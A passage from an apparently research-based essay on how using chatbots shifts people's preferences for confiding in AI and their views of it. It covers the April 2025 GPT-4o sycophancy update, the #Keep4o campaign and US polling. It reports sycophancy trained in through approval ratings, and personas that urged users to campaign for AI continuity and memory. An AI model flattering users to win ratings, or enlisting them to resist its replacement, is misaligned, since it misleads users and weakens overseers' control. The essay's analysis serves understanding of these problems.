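The human listeners were a weak comparison for the AI, because they were untrained strangers who wrote about 15 words per message while the AI wrote about 57. Even so, the AI had no general advantage over them among people who had wanted a human listener.

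Satisfaction scores from volunteers therefore call for caution. If only the families who wanted an AI tutor tried one, their ratings would probably overstate how much other families would like it. Still, participants who had wanted a human were more likely to choose AI next time if they had talked to a chatbot, even though they found the experience lukewarm.

### A month with ChatGPT

Five minutes is very short, and Shi and colleagues asked about future choices immediately afterwards. They therefore also used data from a 28-day trial that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had run with 981 people. Participants used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. Some received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others received a non-personal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest could talk about anything.

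Participants said at the start and again at the end whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could tick more than one option. The share who ticked AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who ticked a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended on what people had talked about.

| Topic of conversations | Would choose AI, start → end | Would choose a human, start → end |
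|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

A month of discussing history and technology with ChatGPT did not make people want to confide in it. People who could choose their topics became more inclined to confide in AI, probably because some of them brought up personal matters. On average, about 10% of their conversations were for emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group. A small amount of personal talk may therefore be enough to cause this change, though the trial did not test this directly.

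When Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) first reported the trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, they pointed out that no group went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could have caused changes that everyone shared. Such effects could explain the overall rise from 25.4% to 31.9%. They are much less likely to explain the difference between the three groups, which went through the same month.

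However, the personal group was already 11 points more willing to choose AI than the non-personal group at the start. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting preference. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained after dropouts and exclusions.

They also looked for conversational habits that correlated with a later preference for AI. Among the AI's habits, the best predictor was how often it validated the user's feelings. But they didn't randomize how often it did this, and a person already warming to the chatbot may have told it more about her feelings and so received more validation.

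### How far the loop could go

If talking to AI makes people choose it more often, and choosing it leads to more talking, a small early lead for AI could grow. The two percentages from the five-minute experiment allow a rough estimate of how much it could grow.

Suppose everyone has one conversation per round, and the share who have it with an AI, p, equals the share who preferred AI at the end of the previous round. After each round, 70.1% of those who talked to an AI prefer AI, compared with 45.5% of everyone else.

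next p = 0.701p + 0.455(1 − p) = 0.455 + 0.246p

Over three rounds, the share of people who prefer AI rises from 30% to 53%, 59% and then 60%, or falls from 90% to 68%, 62% and then 61%. Whatever the starting share, it settles near 60%, where another round leaves it unchanged.

0.455 ÷ (1 − 0.246) ≈ 0.60

The loop amplifies outside influences, but only moderately. If a better model raised both percentages by 5 points, preference for AI would rise by 5 points in the first round and eventually by about 6.6 in total. The loop would run away only if the two percentages were almost 100 points apart, with nearly everyone preferring whatever they had used last.

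In practice, more people may talk to AI than would choose to, because it is available at three in the morning, when a friend usually isn't. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of Reddit posts, which found that people mostly stumbled into emotional conversations with products like ChatGPT without seeking them out. In the calculation, the figure would rise no higher than 70.1% even if nobody could ever reach a human.

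The calculation applies averages from people who were given a listener at random to people who choose their own. Someone who wants an AI and gets one will probably stay with AI more often than 70.1% of the time, since that average includes people who had wanted a human. People who want a human and get one will probably keep their preference too. Preferences would then change more slowly than in the example, and might settle at a different level.

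Researchers also don't know how long the effect of one conversation lasts. Kirk and colleagues had 1,506 people talk to an AI once and questioned them again a month later. Whether the model had been warm or formal made no detectable difference to their interest in AI companionship, but it did make a difference in a parallel trial where people had conversations every weekday.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the two percentages would stay the same over the years. If people ask their friends for support less often, their friends may get worse at giving it, and talking to a human would then do less to bring people back to confiding in humans. This is speculation, but it is one way a loop that looks stable today could shift people further toward confiding in AI. Shi and colleagues leave open whether most people will keep preferring other humans or some will eventually never prefer them.

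The 60% is also only the share who would choose an AI over a stranger. In the 28-day trial, the human could be a friend or a therapist, and 82% of participants ticked the option of talking to a human at the start. All these figures are stated preferences, and nobody recorded whom the participants turned to the next time they were upset.

### Did people learn something, or start to want something else?

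The change in preferences could have two explanations, and a woman would choose the same survey answer under either. She may always have wanted a listener who made her feel understood, and then found that an AI did this better than she had assumed. Or she may have wanted at first to talk to someone who knew her, but come to care more about getting an answer straight away after a month of patient, instant replies.

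The difference matters when deciding whether a technology is good for people. In the first case, she knows something that non-users don't, and they would be wise to listen to her. In the second, the standard she judges by has changed, like that of the invented family whose priorities swapped after a year with AI tutors. Her approval is then weaker evidence for people who don't share the new standard.

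The five-minute experiment mostly fits the first reading. People's ratings of AI's support rose sharply, but five minutes seems too short to change what someone wants from a confidant, and the conversation was far from what L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that people underestimated how much an AI companion would help. In one of its experiments, talking to the companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube. Someone who became more willing to use a companion after trying one could simply have corrected a mistaken forecast.

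What people learn from one conversation may not hold over time, though. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026) describes a trial of 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia. For two weeks, each student texted a random fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. But after two weeks, only those who had texted another student were less lonely, and chatting with Sam had helped no more than keeping the journal.

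This fits the earlier finding if a chatbot relieves loneliness for an evening without making a person less lonely in general. A student could correctly learn that Sam cheers her up, then wrongly conclude that Sam will solve her loneliness. The researchers note that the result may not apply to people with fewer chances to meet others, such as isolated elderly people. The students with a human partner were also the most likely to continue after the study ended, which shows that people do not always come to favour the AI when they can see how each option turns out.

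Kirk and colleagues' longer trial doesn't fit either reading easily. For four weeks, 2,028 people talked every weekday to versions of Meta's Llama model. The researchers had adjusted the model's internal workings to vary how strongly each version encouraged a relationship with the user. At first, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference was only 4 points. Yet at the end of the month, people who had used the friendlier versions were 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship, although their emotional and social health was no better.

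Psychologists distinguish wanting something from liking it, since someone may keep checking a phone without much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of their participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. If these people had simply been learning how good the AI was, their interest should have faded along with their enjoyment. There is also no sign that they had changed their view of what makes a good companion. Another 45% came to want and like the AI more, so learning could still explain their increased interest.

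Better evidence could separate these explanations.

- Researchers could ask people what they value in a listener both before and after they use an AI. Shi and colleagues asked how important each of the four qualities was, but only before the conversation. If people had learned something, their ratings of the AI would move while the importance they gave to each quality stayed the same.
- They could give some people the information without the experience, for example by showing them other users' conversations and ratings. If their preferences moved as far as those of people who had used the AI, learning would be enough to explain the change.
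- They could tell users about a result like the one from British Columbia. A person who prefers a chatbot because she thinks it will make her less lonely has reason to reconsider. A person who now mainly wants a quick reply does not.
- They could follow people for a year and check whether those who switched to AI were better off by the standard they held at the start, which the researchers would have to record before anyone used it.

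### Wanting to use AI and approving of it

A person can want to use a technology again without thinking it is good for society. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) examined how broadly a first conversation with a chatbot affects people's attitudes. They ran the experiment in April 2023, when many people had little or no experience with chatbots like these. Some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. The others had none and served as a control group, which the studies of emotional support lacked.

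The conversation made people fear the chatbot less and enjoy it more. They also became more critical and realistic about what it could do. Some of the reassurance carried over to familiar, concrete uses of AI, such as in medicine, but not to more abstract or speculative ones. Their hopes for what AI could do for society did not change.

The study had only 220 participants, so the researchers could have missed a small change in those hopes, and it used GPT-3.5, a much weaker conversationalist than today's models. Longer use may also have broader effects. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with the friendlier models raised people's belief that AI systems really are conscious by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, while a single conversation had no detectable effect. That belief was about AI in general and could affect how people think society should treat AI systems, but it is not the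 same as approval.

A mother might therefore renew her son's AI tutor every term but vote against putting AI tutors in every school. If the council took renewals as a sign of public support, it would wrongly count her as being in favor.

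## GPT-4o, its misleading approval ratings and the campaign to keep it

A company can make the same mistake as that council if it treats people's willingness to use a product as proof that the product serves them well. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Less than four months later, it tried to withdraw the model and found out how attached some users had become.

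### How thumbs-up ratings entered the training

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users or flattered them even when that made its answers less accurate or its advice worse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

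To adjust a model like GPT-4o, OpenAI first trains it on examples of good answers. Then the model writes answers to many prompts, and OpenAI uses several reward signals to score each answer on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the result depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how much weight it gives each one.

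The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI has not published the weights, but an invented example shows how a small change could do this. A user asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on expected thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the thumbs signal has weight w, the totals are:

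Honest answer: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

Flattering answer: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w

When w is 0.3, the honest answer totals 7.1 and the flattering one 6.9. Raising w to 0.4 changes the totals to 6.8 and 7.2, so training starts to favour flattery even though the answers and their individual scores haven't changed.

The thumbs data may not have been the main cause. The update also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of earlier chats, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and outsiders can't check it without access to the training.

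### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it, and three of the tests bear on what went wrong.

- In offline evaluations, the model worked through prepared tasks in areas such as maths, coding and chat. The results were generally good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's own Model Spec discouraged it.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with those of people on the old one. The users seemed to like the update.
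- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly name sycophancy as the problem.

OpenAI sided with the users. It is hard to justify overruling good scores because of a vague impression. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, points out that odd models are common in development and that their faults can be very hard to identify.

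The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it relied on the same kind of feedback as the training. ChatGPT would tell a user that her plan was brilliant and then invite her to rate the answer. If thumbs-up data had taught the model to flatter, more thumbs-up from flattered users could not reveal the mistake. In the invented town, the tutoring company's score rose when the tutor set easier exercises, whereas ChatGPT raised its score by influencing the people who rated it.

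The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, reports that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, and that managers overruled the team because A/B tests showed users coming back. Daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. In its own account, OpenAI discusses ratings more than return visits, but a flattering model could do well on both.

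The fault became obvious within days of release. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it thanked the people who had spoken up. So user feedback also helped to correct the mistake. Unlike a thumbs-up, a written complaint can describe what is wrong with an answer.

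OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B results were good. But the withdrawn update had only worsened an existing tendency. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the New York Times investigation, dates one of the first signs to March, when company leaders were getting emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

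### People rate flattering advice more highly

OpenAI's explanation assumes that people prefer a model that takes their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. (Cheng and colleagues had reported two of the three, with 1,604 people, in a preprint of October 2025.)

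The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models, including GPT-4o, told users they had acted well. The models did so 49% more often than humans did. One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

In the experiment closest to ordinary use, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. One version endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved of what they had done. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

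| Participant's rating | Difference after the sycophantic chat | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.04 | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −0.49 | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's answers | +0.46 | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.61 | +13% |

People therefore rated the advice that left them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour more highly. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more, and often described it as "objective" or "fair". When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those with the disapproving AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the sycophantic one.

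The two other experiments used written replies to imagined disputes. In one, Cheng and colleagues showed everyone AI-written text but told some people a human had written it. People who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less and rated it lower, but a sycophantic reply swayed them just as much. The other experiment compared a warm, human-like style with a neutral one. Style made no clear difference to how much the replies swayed people or whether they would come back. A developer might therefore be able to keep a friendly tone while removing automatic agreement, although reading one reply is very different from months of conversation.

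The experiments did not include a neutral AI because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the gap in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism more than a liking for flattery. Either way, a company choosing between two versions would be tempted to pick the less critical one, since it would score better. Participants also reported only whether they intended to return, though their answers are consistent with the return visits that the New York Times described.

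Unlike most of the persuasion experiments, these show an AI's behaviour changing what people think of the AI itself. But participants were judging the AI as a source of advice, not deciding whether society should adopt or restrict it.

### Removing GPT-4o and bringing it back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, made it the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, thousands of people were posting petitions and complaints, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that one student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days as an option for paying users.

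OpenAI (2026) later said that some of these customers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. But in late September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that even when users chose GPT-4o, the system could now switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

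On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. A petition to keep it collected about 21,000 signatures, but OpenAI retired the model as planned. The protest in August had kept it available for just over six months. Software developers could still use a fixed version from November 2024, but on 17 February OpenAI removed the later version, which was closer to what ChatGPT users had known.

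OpenAI justified the decision partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) calculated that this was about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users.

The percentage understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it. The total included free users, who could not select the model, and paying users had to pick it over a newer default. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. That is still a small minority, partly because of OpenAI's decisions about access and defaults. Usage figures can also make a model look better than it is, as the return visits in April did for GPT-4o.

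### Who campaigned, and what they said

Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the #Keep4o hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks; 6% did both. One person called the model a partner in a creative business and said losing it without notice was a huge blow. Another had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui".

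Many users also objected to how OpenAI made the change. Lai found that 52% of posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed" also mentioned rights, choice or fair treatment, compared with 15% of posts with little or no mention of losing a choice. Only 31 posts used such strong words, so the comparison is rough. Posts about losing a choice were not clearly more likely to express grief or attachment, which suggests that the anger about choice was partly separate from those feelings.

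The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts. Wu's later collection has 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages and runs to the end of March 2026. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. Of the posts that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, 31% mentioned the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 29% mentioned users' rights. A post could give two reasons. Few posts were mainly about switching to something else.

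Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to classify the posts, so any bias in that model could have affected the counts. Both studies also count posts, not people, and the average account in Wu's collection posted about ten times. The studies show what committed campaigners argued, but not how most GPT-4o users felt. People who were glad to see GPT-4o go had little reason to use the hashtag.

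### Did chatbots campaign for themselves?

Users could easily have asked GPT-4o to write their appeals, and some may well have done so, but nobody appears to have verified a case. Lai and Wu studied what the posts argued, not how they were written. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that users sent death threats to OpenAI employees in the model's own words, but an allegation in a post partly written with AI is weak evidence. In the clearest known case of GPT-4o writing about its own removal, OpenAI itself had the model write its own eulogy during the launch of GPT-5.

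More detailed reports describe chatbots urging people to speak up for AI in general. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, described AI "personas", characters with a recognisable style and set of interests that emerged in long conversations. Lopez called them spiral personas because they wrote so much about spirals. The personas claimed to be conscious and persuaded users to promote their interests, for instance by helping to "awaken" more personas.

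CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes how some users then set up forums and websites, published manifestos and advocated for AI rights, above all the right to some form of memory and continuity. Many said they hoped developers would train later models on these texts. Such training could make similar personas more likely, although nobody has shown that this has happened.

In the discussion below *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez said she had recorded 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that the total was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. It is hard to tell from her guess how common such cases are, because she had searched for a particular kind of text, many conversations never appear online, and ChatGPT alone had hundreds of millions of users. Readers associated the personas especially with GPT-4o, but one person who had spent months absorbed in such conversations reported recreating the same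 persona on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi.

Lopez and her readers disagreed about who was influencing whom. She called the personas parasitic when they harmed the user, and thought most did, though she also described many cases as fairly benign. One reader replied that someone who believes a chatbot can suffer may campaign for it out of misguided altruism, a voluntary choice that is nothing like hosting a parasite. Lopez answered that the AI had also inflated these users' sense of their own importance. Another reader thought the chatbot merely amplified ideas users had brought to it.

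Complete transcripts would help to settle this, particularly if they showed whether the user or the chatbot first raised AI rights. Researchers would also need to know what the users believed beforehand. The reports show that a chatbot can produce text asking people to take its side, and that some of them do, but without that information they can't show how many would have held the same views anyway.

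### Manipulation, benefit or loyalty

One interpretation of #Keep4o is that GPT-4o manipulated its users into defending it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety problem in itself. Even if neither the model nor OpenAI planned this, training that rewards approval could produce a model that people become attached to, and their attachment would make the model harder to replace.

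The experiments on sycophancy support the first half of that explanation, since people wanted to return to an AI that took their side. The experiments don't explain why users wanted GPT-4o in particular, because sycophancy was common in the other models too. OpenAI had also withdrawn the worst version more than three months before the protest. The campaign to keep GPT-4o went against OpenAI's wishes, whereas Facebook and TikTok ran their campaigns themselves.

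The users' own explanation was that GPT-4o had helped them. They could judge some kinds of help well. Someone who uses a chatbot for creative work, for example, can compare two models' drafts and see which is more useful. It is harder to judge whether a chatbot has improved one's mental health or given good advice about a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the less constructive advice more highly. One post in Lai's collection credited GPT-4o with saving its author from anxiety and depression. That may be true, but people whom the model had harmed would not have been drawn to the hashtag. The Decoder reports that among the cases the New York Times investigated, nine people were hospitalized and three died. Neither the posts nor these cases show how the average user fared.

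*Empathy Is Not What Changed* also tested the common complaint that later models were cold, and reached the conclusion in its title. If that is right, users may have missed something else, such as a familiar style or a readiness to agree. They could still reasonably prefer the old model even if it was no more empathetic than later ones.

Ordinary loyalty to a product could also explain much of the campaign. In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its recipe after taste tests favoured a sweeter one, then brought the old drink back within three months because customers were angry. People dislike losing something familiar, especially when a company gives them no choice, which fits well with Lai's findings on forced change. Loyalty explains the posts about grief less well, though customers had mourned other chatbots before GPT-4o, when the companion app Soulmate closed and when Replika removed its romantic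 features.

These explanations can all be true of different people, or even of one person. They differ in how users would react to learning why GPT-4o behaved as it did. A woman who valued its praise of her writing would have reason to reconsider if she learned that training on approval could reward praise whether or not it was deserved, but someone who simply liked its style, or had built his working day around it, would not. The #Keep4o posts can't show how many users were in each position, but the campaign as a whole can be explained without manipulation.

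Its results also suggest that committed users had limited power over OpenAI. The company reversed its decision in August 2025, just after taking the default model away from a very large number of people. Posting peaked around the final retirement in February, when far fewer people still used GPT-4o, but OpenAI went ahead with it.

The campaign may have had a more lasting effect on GPT-4o's successors. When discussing ChatGPT's safety, OpenAI had listed less unhealthy emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. It later said that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered a friendlier style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. After the failure in April 2025, the company had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight than quick ratings. Many of these supporters had used GPT-4o for months, so their opinions were much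 more considered than a thumbs-up, but some had acquired their taste for that kind of warmth by using GPT-4o.

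## Public opinion on AI as its use spread

The people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o were a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, so their campaign is weak evidence of how most people's views of AI have changed. Population surveys are a broader test. In the United States, where several pollsters have repeated the same questions, approval of AI has fallen since ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Hundreds of millions of people began consulting AI systems over the same period, so approval should have risen if using AI or hearing its arguments strongly pushed people towards approving of it.

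### Use rose, and so did concern

OpenAI has said that 100 million people a week were using ChatGPT in November 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, track how many American adults have used it. For attitudes, Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It has kept the same wording since December 2022. (The 2021 question also explained what AI programs do, so that year's figure is less comparable.)

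The table shows these figures alongside the progress of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The Act bans some uses of AI outright and places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and assessing pupils.

| Year | ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | US adults who have used ChatGPT | US adults more concerned than excited | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | 37% | European Commission proposes it (April) |
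| 2022 | Launched 30 November | – | 38% | Member states agree their position (December) |
| 2023 | 100 million | 18% | 52% | Parliament and member states reach a deal (December) |
| 2024 | 200 million | 23% | 51% | Enters into force (August) |
| 2025 | 800 million | 34% | 50% | First bans apply (February) |
| 2026 | 1.2 billion | 44% | 52% | Postponement of high-risk duties becomes law (July) |

Concern about AI rose by 14 percentage points between December 2022 and August 2023, when fewer than one in five American adults had tried ChatGPT. It rose by 16 points among people aged 65 and over, who are among the least likely to use chatbots. Personal use therefore can't have been the main cause of the increase, and news coverage is a likelier one. Over the next three years, the share of adults who had used ChatGPT more than doubled, but concern hardly changed.

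Overall concern about AI stayed flat because changes in two age groups roughly cancelled out. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT. So concern rose most in an age group that uses AI a lot, which is the opposite of what we would expect if using AI strongly reduced concern.

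In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Data ending in 2025 could have suggested that people were coming to view AI more favorably as they became familiar with it. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports that views became more negative as use increased. In that poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, up 11 points in a year according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

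Americans turned against AI even as fewer of them thought it performed worse than people. Gallup found that between 2023 and 2026 the share who rated AI as worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. In the last year of that period, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 73% to 79%. These findings are consistent, since an AI that drives as well as a person is a bigger threat to drivers' jobs. Evidence that a technology performs well can therefore count against it if people fear the effects of its success.

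All of these surveys are American, and the United States may not be typical. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, note that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked the question. That comparison doesn't show whether opinion in any of these countries improved as more people used AI.

### What frequent users think of regulation

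People who use AI more might have become friendlier to it even if the country as a whole did not. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks down its results by how often people had used AI in the past month, and counts those who answered "many times" or "almost every day" as heavy users. These are its figures for June and July 2026.

| | Non-users | Heavy users |
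|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's impact on the US to be negative | 54% | 29% |
| Expect a positive effect on education and skills | 14% | 44% |
| Expect a negative effect on privacy and data security | 68% | 69% |
| Think government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 63% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% |

Heavy AI users are much more hopeful than non-users about the technology's overall impact, but they support regulation nearly as strongly and are no less worried about privacy. A Johns Hopkins University survey from June 2026 also found support for more regulation among daily AI users.

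Gottfried and colleagues also found that people separate a product's usefulness from its effect on society. Among American adults, 30% said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. But looking 20 years ahead, 40% of the same people expected AI to be bad for society and 16% expected it to be good.

Some older evidence suggests that support for regulation could weaken. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national American survey from 2023. People who placed more trust in AI systems and the companies behind them were less inclined to support restrictions, from slowing development to banning some kinds of AI, while people who trusted the government more were more inclined to support them. If using AI made people trust its makers, demand for rules might fall. So far that trust is low. About six in ten Americans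 told Pew that they had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 31% to 27% between 2025 and 2026.

### When AI becomes a moral issue

Some people have come to object to AI on moral grounds. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, examined American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI used moral language roughly as much as those on vaccines and genetically modified food. Moral language in AI headlines rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

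The researchers then asked representative samples of Americans about several applications, including AI art and romantic companions. Depending on the application, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright. Most of these opponents gave answers that psychologists treat as signs of a moral conviction. They said that they would still object if the application proved beneficial, that using it rarely was no better than using it often, and that it was wrong in every society.

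Some participants returned 75 or 573 days after the first study to do a task in which AI could help them. Those who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralization in the first study used AI 42% less (a standard deviation measures how far people typically differ from the average). Because moralization was measured first, it is unlikely that people were inventing a moral objection to excuse a choice they had just made. This doesn't prove that their moral views caused them to use AI less, since something else about them could explain both.

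The paper suggests that feelings often come first and practical reasons later, because moral objectors usually explained themselves in practical terms. That may be right, but an objection that ignores consequences is not necessarily a poor one. Many people would oppose buying votes even with proof that it made elections run more smoothly. In a later essay, Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that refusing AI on principle could be reasonable but questions whether it is.

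One study found that people who moralize one application of AI tend to moralize the others, so its researchers describe a single general attitude to AI. *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) asked Americans about 100 uses of AI and found that five perceived qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability) predicted 91% of the variation in how acceptable a use was on average. The two findings are compatible, because some people object to AI more than others across all its uses, and nearly everyone finds some uses worse than others.

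This moral opposition is a kind of technomoral change that works against the technology. AI has led people to form new standards, much as it led them to demand explainability, and some of those standards make its benefits irrelevant. For example, a chatbot might persuade someone who holds such a standard that AI tutors raise marks, but that would not answer her objection.

### What the surveys cannot rule out

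These results count heavily against a strong version of the claim, that widespread use of AI is enough to make a society approve of it. ChatGPT's weekly users grew twelvefold in under three years, yet Americans were at least as worried about AI at the end of that period as at the start. Any influences that improved opinion of AI were too weak to outweigh those that worsened it.

A weaker influence could have gone unnoticed. In the experiment on historical summaries, GPT-4o's default text moved readers by about 2.5 points on a 0–100 scale. If chatbots' lean moved every user's opinion of AI by the same amount, the average opinion among American adults would move by roughly 1.2 points, since about 49% of them use chatbots.

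2.5 × 0.49 ≈ 1.2

Pew's margin of error in 2026 was 1.8 points. Pew reports the share of people in each category, not an average position on a scale, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a shift of this size would be very hard to detect in its results over time.

Approval might also have been even lower without chatbots. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% to 71% in Pew's surveys, but overall concern rose by only one point. Good experiences with chatbots may have offset some of the new worry, or the people who feared for jobs may already have been concerned about AI. National averages can't distinguish these explanations because there is no comparable population in which nobody used ChatGPT.

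Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve the problem, because people decide for themselves whether to use AI. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys of 2026, the share expecting a negative impact fell from 34% to 29% among heavy users and rose from 46% to 54% among non-users. This gap could have widened without use or non-use changing anyone's mind, because Annenberg sorted people into the groups afresh each time. Opinion in the whole sample barely changed, while the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Some people who disliked AI may have stopped using it, which would have moved the two groups' averages apart. The groups of non-users were also small, at about 200 and 250 people, so part of the change may be chance.

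If using AI changes people's opinions, it may change their views of particular applications rather than of AI as a whole. When Annenberg asked about 13 areas of life, Americans who expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research outnumbered those who expected a negative one by 41 points. For privacy, those who expected a negative effect led by 63 points. Answers to a general question about "AI" combine these differing views. The largest gap between heavy users and non-users in the table above concerns education, where many people have seen what a chatbot can do. Voters in the invented town might therefore support AI tutors even while telling a pollster that AI worried them. Self-selection could explain the education gap too.

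Few companies appear to have told their chatbots to promote AI, and the published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic forbid hidden agendas. The years since 2022 are therefore mostly a test of how much chatbots change people's opinions of AI without being told to. A deliberate campaign would probably have more effect on each person it reached.

### Three speeds of change

People can adopt AI, change their stated attitudes to it, and change their values at different speeds. The common claim that AI is changing society's values at unprecedented speed mixes up the three.

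Adoption is easy to measure and has been very fast. The contraceptive pill took about five years to reach 6.5 million American women, while ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users within a year. (A free website is much easier to try than a prescription drug.)

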